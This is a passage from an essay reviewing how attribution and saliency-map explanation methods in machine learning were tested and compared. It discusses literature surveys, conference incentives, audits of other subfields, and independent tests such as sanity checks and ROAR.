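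Some inventors designed careful tests. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, simulated LIME's intended users. They declared some input features untrustworthy and checked whether a user could tell from LIME's explanations which predictions depended on those features. They also trained pairs of models that looked equally accurate during development but differed in accuracy on new data, and checked whether the explanations would help a user pick the better one. These tests suited LIME's purpose, but their results can't be compared with those of a method tested by deleting pixels.

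Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation had improved, and cite lower figures from two earlier reviews. Adadi and Berrada reported in 2018 that 5% of the papers they analysed had evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found that 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

The jump from 5% to 58% probably exaggerates the improvement. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites what appears to be the same 5% figure, but describes it as the share of 381 papers that explicitly focused on evaluation. That definition would exclude a paper that proposed a method and tested it briefly. Nauta and colleagues also chose prominent conferences, where reviewers may ask for more evidence. The trend within their own sample is better evidence, and it is modest. The share of papers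 with a quantitative test rose slightly from 2016 to 2020, and the share with only anecdotes fell.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56% of them, the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, which suggests that testing it had become more common. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, although about 20% were presented as mainly theoretical. New evaluation metrics appeared in 17% of the papers, which would be roughly a hundred metrics, so the number of metrics was growing along with the number of methods. The share proposing a new method was 77%, somewhat lower than the 86% (312 of 361) in the earlier review.

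A language model sorted these papers by answering twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. It did not assess the quality of the faithfulness tests. The team checked only about one answer per question, so errors could change the 11% and 17% figures substantially.

### Why do the counts of user studies differ so much?

Authors can also test an explanation on people, for example by asking them to predict the model's output from it. In Nauta and colleagues' review of 312 papers, 22% included a user study, and the share stayed at around 20% from year to year. Fewer than a quarter of those with a user study, about 16 papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

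Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) arrived at a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. They then searched the titles and abstracts for terms suggesting an evaluation with people, such as "human experiment" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers. They read these and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

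| Review | Papers counted | How the team looked for human studies | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | people read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explanation, 2023–2024 | a language model answered questions about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI, about a decade | search terms in titles and abstracts, then people read 253 papers | 0.7% |

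The 22% and 0.7% figures are compatible because they are shares of very different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at a selective conference. Suh and colleagues included everything in the database that mentioned explainable AI, even work that used explanations for scientific discovery and had no new method to test on people.

The two teams also searched for human studies differently. Suh and colleagues could find a study only if the title or abstract mentioned it in one of their listed phrases, which did not include "user study". Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 papers from twelve conferences, and the rest of the literature, over a longer period, is unlikely to have added only about sixty more. The 0.7% is therefore a lower limit. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have been imprecise, but point out that even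 a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

The gap between 22% and 11% may also come from the choice of conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their questions on papers from two other conferences in 2025, one on computer vision and one on language, and found that 19% to 20% of the papers at each included a user study.

Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. In 13 of the 128, the authors did not report how many people took part, and several others had only two or three experts. Some authors simply asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

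The shortage of user studies matters more for claims that an explanation is useful than for claims that it is faithful. Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard and compare an untested explanation method to a drug released without clinical trials. Ancona and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect and penalise those that better reflect the network. On faithfulness, Ancona and colleagues have the stronger case, since participants might well approve of a map as false as Grad-CAM's highlighting of the dead strip. But a user study is necessary when inventors claim that an explanation helps someone do something, and Suh and colleagues are right that such claims often went untested.

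### How many papers compared rival methods?

Two papers can both include quantitative tests without giving results that can be compared. Suppose one team blacks out the top-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs and reports how far the classifier's score falls, while another team blurs the top-scoring pixels in medical scans and reports the fall in its own classifier's score. Both papers would count towards the 58%, but nobody could use the two numbers to decide which method is better.

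None of these reviews recorded how many competing methods a typical attribution paper included. The nearest figure for recent work comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used a language model to check whether papers claimed to "compare and benchmark" against existing methods. It found that 74% of the papers did, and about 65% at the two additional conferences. By 2023, most papers therefore reported some comparison, but comparing against one method on one dataset would have been enough to count. The papers also covered explanation methods of every kind, and only 18% were about attribution.

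*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct count for a related family of methods, counterfactual explanations. These tell people what would have changed an outcome, such as "if you had earned $1,000 more, you would have got the loan". The paper surveyed 100 methods for producing such explanations and found that the inventors of only 40 reported any comparative test. Some of those 40 were compared only with variants of themselves, so fewer still were compared with rival methods. The inventors of only 7 of the 100 compared methods in a user study. Keane and colleagues noted that comparisons were more common in the newer papers, which fits the higher figure for 2023 and 2024.

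Counterfactual methods may not be typical of attribution, but reviewers elsewhere described a similar shortage. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found few contributions focused on comparing methods. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) identified four papers that explicitly compared explanation methods and 23 that combined several in one system. In 2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* listed the lack of rigorous comparison with alternatives among the field's technical problems.

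When inventors did compare their method with others, they usually chose the conditions themselves. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) notes that inventors often used only a few of the available metrics. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) adds that datasets, models and testing procedures differed between papers, and that changing any of these can greatly alter how the same methods rank. Inventors were therefore free to look for conditions in which their own method came first, whether or not they did so. The ImageNet organisers had removed that freedom by fixing the images and the score and withholding the test labels. Without such an arrangement, someone might read in two attribution papers that each new method had beaten integrated gradients, and still not know which of the two to use.

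## Why did researchers keep inventing attribution methods instead of comparing them?

Researchers were warned repeatedly that the field needed better comparisons. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that people largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and asked for evidence that would let them compare methods. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised habits across machine learning, such as presenting guesses as explanations or making several changes to a method without testing which ones helped. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and seldom made claims that a test could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues found much the same faults in 2026. They concluded that researchers knew about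 these faults, but the aims of explanations, the tests and the eventual uses did not match one another.

So ignorance is a poor explanation, and researchers have offered several others. Few people have studied the incentives directly, for example by tracking what happens to comparison papers after submission. Conference rules and publication counts are on record, but the claim that incentives led researchers to invent methods instead of comparing them rests mostly on the judgement of people who worked under those incentives. Lipton and Steinhardt called their own account of the causes speculative.

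### Did the missing answer key prevent comparison?

The lack of ground truth was probably not the main reason researchers did not compare attribution methods. Audits of three fields with clear scores, published in 2019 and 2020, found that researchers there often had not compared their methods well either.

One of the fields is pruning, which means removing parameters from a network to make it smaller or faster while losing as little accuracy as possible. Size, speed and accuracy can all be measured, yet Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, could not work out from the literature which methods were best. They collected 81 papers, with results on 49 datasets and 132 network designs. The most popular pairing of dataset and network appeared in only 22 of the papers. More than a quarter of the papers included no comparison with an earlier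 pruning method, and another quarter included a comparison with only one. Dozens of methods had never been used as a comparison in any later paper. Some researchers had rediscovered methods from the late 1980s.

The reported numbers were also hard to compare. "Pruned %" meant the share of parameters removed in some papers and the share remaining in others. When the team pruned over 800 networks under controlled conditions, which method won depended partly on the score used. On one ImageNet network, ranking all the parameters together gave better accuracy for a given size, but ranking them within each layer gave better accuracy for a given theoretical speed. The inventor of either method could truthfully claim a win by reporting only the score that favored it.

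Metric learning is a more troubling case because researchers did share datasets and compare methods. The aim is to train a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph finds others of the same thing. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of the comparisons were unfair. In one widely cited 2017 paper, the new method used a network that was more accurate than its rivals' networks before any metric learning began. Most researchers tuned their methods on the test images. Many also copied the low scores that earlier papers reported for two methods from 2006, instead of running those methods properly themselves.

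Musgrave and colleagues then used the same network and tuning procedure to test 13 training objectives, one of them both with and without an added procedure for selecting training examples. In one of their two set-ups, the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, came first on a standard set of bird photographs, where its closest match was correct 68.1% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best newer method beat it by three to four percentage points. Inventors of newer methods had often reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss.

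The third audit covers recommender systems, which rank items by how likely a person is to want them. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found 26 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural methods for the task. They could reproduce the experimental set-up of 12. In 8 of these, the neural method lost to tuned versions of simple, long-known techniques, such as recommending what similar users liked. Adding older linear models to the comparison raised the count to 11. Only one neural method clearly won, and it did so on a single dataset.

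The auditors may have picked fields where they already suspected trouble, so we can't use their counts to estimate how common bad comparison is in machine learning as a whole. But the counts do show that a clear score was not enough to make researchers compare methods well. Something besides a missing answer key must have caused the poor comparisons, and it probably affected attribution research too.

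### What did the conferences ask for?

Machine-learning researchers publish their most prominent work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers decide what gets in. In 2013, the year occlusion and gradient saliency maps appeared, the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, issued their *Reviewer Instructions* (2013). They told reviewers that they preferred papers exploring new territory to papers that advanced the state of the art "only incrementally". A solid paper in a new direction, they wrote, was "taking a risk that we want to reward". Reviewers gave each paper a separate impact score of 2 if it differed enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on some of the community, or 1 if it was "incremental", even if it was correct and well executed.

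A careful comparison of existing methods could easily look incremental by this standard, but the instructions did not rule it out. Reviewers also had to judge whether experiments supported the claims, and one of the listed signs of significance was a unique conclusion drawn from existing data. *The review process for NIPS 2016* describes four scores: technical quality, novelty or originality, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity. The quality of any comparison with rival methods had no score of its own, as novelty did, and had to count under one of the other headings. The 2016 review criteria from AUAI, the association behind a smaller conference on uncertainty in AI, went further and included whether the authors had left out obvious experiments and whether the evaluation was appropriate. The written criteria therefore gave reviewers the authority to demand comparisons.

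Lipton and Steinhardt write that reviewing favors technical novelty, and many researchers would agree. But the written rules explain only part of the growth in attribution methods. Many of those methods changed a single choice in an existing one, the kind of small step that the 2013 chairs wanted to discourage. If reviewers had followed the instructions strictly, they would have rejected many of these methods.

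Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers were part of the problem. The field had grown rapidly since about 2012, which left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. They suspect that new reviewers were more likely to demand new designs and to be impressed by irrelevant theorems, while overworked experienced ones relied on checklists. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper of his needed more equations, though the colleague was only describing how reviewing worked and didn't endorse it.

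The organisers of another conference, AISTATS, worried about the opposite bias. The 2021 *Reviewer Guidelines* warned that novel work, such as a paper posing a new problem, is "often very easy to criticize", and asked reviewers not to dismiss it. Both complaints could be true if reviewers welcomed new techniques for familiar problems but distrusted work that did not fit the usual form. A new attribution method tested on ImageNet photographs fitted that form, whereas a study of whether such methods worked did not. This explanation is conjecture, and guidelines can't show how reviewers decided.

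### When did comparison papers get a place of their own?

NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) justified it by pointing out that in recent years fewer than five accepted papers a year had focused on proposing a dataset, and only about ten had systematically compared algorithms across a wide range of datasets. They blamed this partly on rules written for papers about algorithms. For instance, main-conference reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but it is often impossible to hide who is hosting a large public dataset. In a page of answers for authors, NeurIPS describes main-conference reviewing as "focused on algorithmic advances, analysis, and applications".

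The new track let reviewers see authors' names and had its own criteria, including documentation of data collection and good reproducibility practice for benchmarks. It also welcomed audits of existing datasets and systematic analyses of existing systems on new data. In its first year, it accepted 174 of 484 submissions (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). That year's papers appeared in separate proceedings, but from 2022 on, the track's papers appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings (NeurIPS, *Datasets and Benchmarks*).

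By then, researchers had been publishing new attribution methods for eight years. The earlier shortage of comparison papers could mean that reviewers rejected them or that few people wrote them, and a count of accepted papers can't show which. The 484 submissions suggest that many researchers were willing to do such work once they had somewhere to send it, though a large share of the submissions may have been new datasets. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite somewhat more direct evidence from Cockburn and colleagues, who reported that replications were accepted at a much lower rate than papers with novel results. A comparison of rival methods isn't quite a replication, but it has the same disadvantage of not introducing a new method.

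The track did not soon change what most interpretability researchers wrote. Of the explanation papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues sorted, 77% still proposed a new method. Srinivas, who helped run a workshop at NeurIPS in 2023, recalls that the organisers explicitly asked for papers on practical applications of explanations and were surprised by how few they received. Creating a venue may not be enough, because researchers who expect to need main-conference papers for their careers may not start the work it would publish.

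Doshi-Velez and Kim, by contrast, describe a strong ethos among human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers of checking that a system does its intended job. For example, the designer of a homework-hint system would test whether students score better after using it. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at HCI venues, though their survey excluded those venues. If machine-learning conferences had adopted this norm, inventors would have had to show that their explanations helped someone. They would not necessarily have had to compare rival methods, because each team could still have tested its own system on its own task.

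### Did heatmaps persuade too easily?

Leavitt and Morcos think pictures made the problem worse. A striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not the picture is faithful, and interpretability researchers produce many of them. Checking methods by eye also does not scale to the number of models and inputs a proper check would require, and it lets researchers see what they hoped to find.

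Leavitt and Morcos object mainly to the claims that accompanied the pictures. A researcher who shows a heatmap and says that it reveals what the network was looking at has not said what result would count against the claim. A falsifiable version might be that deleting the brightest tenth of the pixels will lower the network's score more than deleting a random tenth. The same test would work on a heatmap from a rival method. Leavitt and Morcos still want researchers to use intuition, but as the starting point for a hypothesis that has a stated alternative and is then tested.

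Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized judging by eye more mildly. They thought the usual notions of interpretability were reasonable up to a point, because explanations are for people and people found these notions sensible. But they objected that judging by eye cannot settle comparisons, such as whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that bases its predictions on a few typical examples.

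The argument about pictures is plausible, but none of these critics tested whether heatmaps swayed reviewers. There is also evidence that pictures were not essential. Counterfactual explanations are usually sentences or table rows, yet most of their inventors reported no comparison either. Pruning produces no explanatory pictures. At most, heatmaps made it easier to publish without a quantitative result, because they gave readers something to look at.

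### How much did inventors gain by choosing their own tests?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' account of recommender research centres on researchers' freedom to choose how they test their methods. The 12 papers the team could reproduce used 18 datasets. Researchers measured success on anywhere from the top 1 to the top 300 recommendations, and mostly gave no reason for their choice. With enough combinations of datasets and cutoffs to try, some will favour the new method by luck.

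The team illustrates this with a researcher who computes ten measures and reports only those that pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the new method is no better than the old one and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Under the same assumptions, a researcher who tried all 29 kinds of automated test in Nauta and colleagues' catalogue would have a 77% chance. The true figure would be lower, because many of the tests overlap, and few researchers would try them all.

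Inventors can choose tests that favour their own methods without being dishonest. Someone who believes that a good explanation should be stable will choose a test of stability, and may have designed the method to be stable. Nauta and colleagues' catalogue shows how much choice inventors had, but not how often they used it to favour their own methods, because the evidence would be only in experiments they ran and didn't report. Free choice of tests explains misleading comparisons better than missing ones, since a researcher who could pick a favourable test had good reason to run at least one.

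### Did different goals make comparison pointless?

Some researchers would say that attribution methods serve different purposes, so a single ranking would be meaningless. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg complain that the purpose of explanation algorithms is often unclear and that papers scarcely discuss it. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, the respondents who used attribution reported 16 techniques between them.

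Doshi-Velez and Kim take this argument further, saying that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. No one can list every situation in which a self-driving car must behave safely, and a bank may want fair loan decisions without being able to define fairness completely. If people could write a complete test, they could apply it to the model directly and would have much less need for an explanation. So explanations are most in demand where a score is hardest to write. Pruning is different because everyone knows what a smaller and equally accurate network would look like.

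Even so, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed comparing methods in a large table, with a row for each real task, such as helping doctors identify pneumonia patients, and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did on the task with that method. Researchers could then look for groups of tasks on which the same methods succeed, perhaps because the users have similar expertise or equally little time. They could use these groups to predict which methods would suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling in the table would be expensive.

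Different goals can justify having more than one best method, but not failing to compare methods that share a goal. Grad-CAM and its many variants, for example, all highlight the image regions behind a classifier's answer. Neural network pruning also has several goals, including less storage, less computation and lower energy use, and each favours different methods. Blalock and colleagues recommended that pruning researchers report both size and speed rather than give up on comparison.

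### Were user studies too expensive?

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely they involve people. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users such as doctors do their real task. A human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric instead of people. They considered this last kind most appropriate once human studies had validated the type of model, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

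Researchers might skip studies with people because they take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same point about time and money, but call it anecdotal.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows that a large study was feasible and how hard it is to get a stable answer from one. The team recruited 796 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw bar charts explaining two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and had to pick the model that would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The team tested both on New York listings, so they knew the right answer.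 Some participants saw SHAP scores, some the weights of one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), and some a "placebo" of random bars.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 8 extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge regression came first with the smaller set of features and last with the larger one, so a team that had run only half of the experiment would have reported the wrong general ranking. On the larger set, people who saw random bars, which contained no information, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the lower error on the example shown, which was right in six of the ten examples. SHAP's 69.5% was about 9 points above this placebo. Without the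 placebo, it would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

Dinu and colleagues add that even small details, such as the colours in an interface, can change the results of a user study, so comparing a new method with an old one usually means running a new experiment. This helps explain why user studies were rare and hard to combine. It does not explain the shortage of computational comparisons, which need no participants and could have been run by inventors on their own machines.

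### What was special to interpretability?

Much of this pattern is common across machine learning. Researchers in pruning, metric learning and recommendation also published new methods faster than they compared old ones, chose their own test conditions, and compared their methods with weak baselines. The habit is also old. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, who complained in 1988 that AI researchers rarely published performance evaluations, and a 2009 study of search engines by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that a long series of reported improvements had not added up to meaningful progress.

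Interpretability researchers probably compared their methods even less than pruning researchers did, though the evidence is thin. Keane and colleagues found no comparative test for 60 of 100 counterfactual methods, while Blalock and colleagues found no comparison with an earlier method in just over a quarter of pruning papers. The two teams counted slightly different things, and neither counted attribution methods. Incentives may explain such a gap. Vanschoren and Yeung write that in most of machine learning, a record score on a well-known dataset helps to get a paper accepted, so inventors have to report at least some comparison, however unfair. Attribution researchers had no such score that reviewers could ask for.

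The larger difference is in how easily a bad comparison can be corrected. Three people could overturn years of reported progress in metric learning by running the old methods properly, because everyone already accepted that a search for one bird should return the same kind of bird. Anyone who tried this for attribution would first have had to defend a way of scoring explanations, and the inventors of the losing methods could have blamed the score. Even an agreed score does not guarantee a quick correction. Three years after the pruning audit, another group still titled its paper *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023).

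This difference also weakens the best defence of publishing quickly. Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts argued that a fast and messy literature might make more progress than a slow and careful one. They cited the paper on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, which combined several techniques without testing them separately. Other researchers later found some of those techniques unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that waiting for separate tests might not have been worth the delay. But AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet had already shown that it worked, and researchers later used the same kind of score to identify the unnecessary techniques. Attribution researchers published just as freely but had no comparable score to check their methods.

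## What did the first independent tests of saliency methods find?

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain published two tests of attribution methods under conditions the methods' inventors had not chosen. The testers weren't complete outsiders, since Been Kim, who co-wrote both papers, had helped develop SmoothGrad, one of the methods tested. Kim and Doshi-Velez had called for rigorous evaluation a year earlier. Other teams soon ran their own tests, and critics found faults in most of them.

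### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested this in two ways.

The first way was to overwrite the network's weights, its learned numbers, with random ones. They began at the output layer and worked back towards the input, redrawing the map after each step. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. The second way was to shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled 2, and train a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its map for an image matches the map from a properly trained network, the map can't reveal anything about how images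 relate to labels.

For the first test, the team randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. In both tests, they used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings, computed with and without the plus and minus signs, and SSIM, a standard score for how similar two images look.

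The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In one example, the team applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age. The maps from a trained network and a network with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

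In maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation. But many pixels switched between positive and negative, so the correlation with the original maps, keeping signs, fell to zero almost at once. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird.

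Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. The two looked very similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. Because edges outline objects, a person who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a photo could easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation.

Some later accounts make the result sound worse than it was. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed and that the others gave very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. That is true of guided backpropagation, but SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, and the result for integrated gradients depended on whether one kept the signs. They hoped their paper would be a step toward better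 evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Was the sanity check itself sound?

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, disputed the result within months. In *A Note about* (2018), they reasonably objected that an earlier workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had compared the maps without their signs.

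Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black reference input gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share that many zeros will have a high rank correlation when their signs are ignored, even if they have nothing else in common. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and to zero if they kept the signs. A correlation of about 0.4 is what one would expect from multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers and ignoring the signs.

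They said only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, published that October, reported the correlations both with and without the signs of the attributions. Its warning that a map's appearance can mislead still applies to maps drawn without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph usually has its object in the centre. A random network, like a trained one, may respond mainly to the only object in view, so accurate maps of the two networks can match.

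They therefore built tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to classify the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both halves for a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this time.

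Yona and Greenfeld supported this with example pictures, not measurements, and tested only two methods. A few clear cases are still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But someone looking at the map for an ordinary photograph still could not tell whether the network had learned anything. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the same method could perform very differently when the model and task changed.

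The most thorough criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, which scored poorly on the check. They ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches in each with blurred copies and recording how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, all of which the sanity check had ranked higher.

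One reason is that the check rewards noise. When SSIM compares the same patch of two maps, A and B, it multiplies two factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that drew fresh noise every time would therefore show almost no similarity between its maps and get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods can score well just because their maps are noisy.

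The other reason is that randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers discard a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the weights above them. A correct map should therefore leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Randomising such a layer may barely change the output, in which case a correct map should barely change either.

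Binder and colleagues recommended using the check only to establish whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Passing is also weak evidence, because Grad-CAM passed in 2018 and Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found that it highlighted a strip of the image that their network could not use.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. "Smooth MPRT" (for "model parameter randomisation test") uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. "Efficient MPRT" no longer compares the maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity ξ of the map from the trained network and of the map from a fully randomised one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the score as

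(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the complexity rises from 2 for the trained network to 3 for the random one, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the trained network had the more complex map, which counts against the method. A method that drew noise for both networks would now score about zero instead of near the top. But this version assumes that a random network should produce a more complex map, which is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

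*REPEAT* (2024) uses the efficient version because the original can require a lot of computation. But the original is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists it as a test of faithfulness, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from the new image classifier it introduces. The original test's results leave room for interpretation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports twelve correlations and concludes that its maps depend strongly on the model, although one correlation, from shuffling a single layer, was 0.92.

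### What happens when the important pixels are gone?

Showing that a saliency map depends on the model does not show that the highlighted pixels matter. Researchers commonly test whether they matter by deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring how much worse the network does. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found a serious flaw in this test, which is that a photograph with most of its pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

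They measured the effect on ResNet-50, a standard network that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a flat colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network had not learned to use images like these.

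An artificial example shows how badly testing without retraining can mislead. The team created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

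ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image's pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images. A good map should rank the most useful pixels highest, so the lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method. The baselines were a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector.

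This takes a lot of computing. The team evaluated 18 rankings on three datasets and ran a companion test that kept the top pixels and removed the rest. This required 540 modified datasets and five networks trained on each, or 2,700 networks in all. Few groups had the computing resources for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which each introduced a method, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, because of the computing it requires.

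The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks after the top 90% of pixels were removed, for datasets of bird photographs (Birdsnap) and food photographs (Food 101). The last three methods are applied to the plain gradient.

| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
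| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. The same was true of guided backpropagation and the gradient, even though the gradient had passed the sanity checks. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues write that these three methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but in their table guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on both datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

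SmoothGrad was among the worst methods, but two close variants of it were by far the best. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Both had links to the testers, since VarGrad came from Adebayo and Kim's earlier work, and SmoothGrad-Squared was an unpublished variant that the public SmoothGrad code used by default. The code's default settings therefore did far better in the test than the formula in the SmoothGrad paper.

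Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but they noticed that the two best-performing methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. A network can often make up for scattered missing pixels by using their neighbours. This suggests that ROAR gives higher scores to maps made of solid patches, whether or not they are more faithful.

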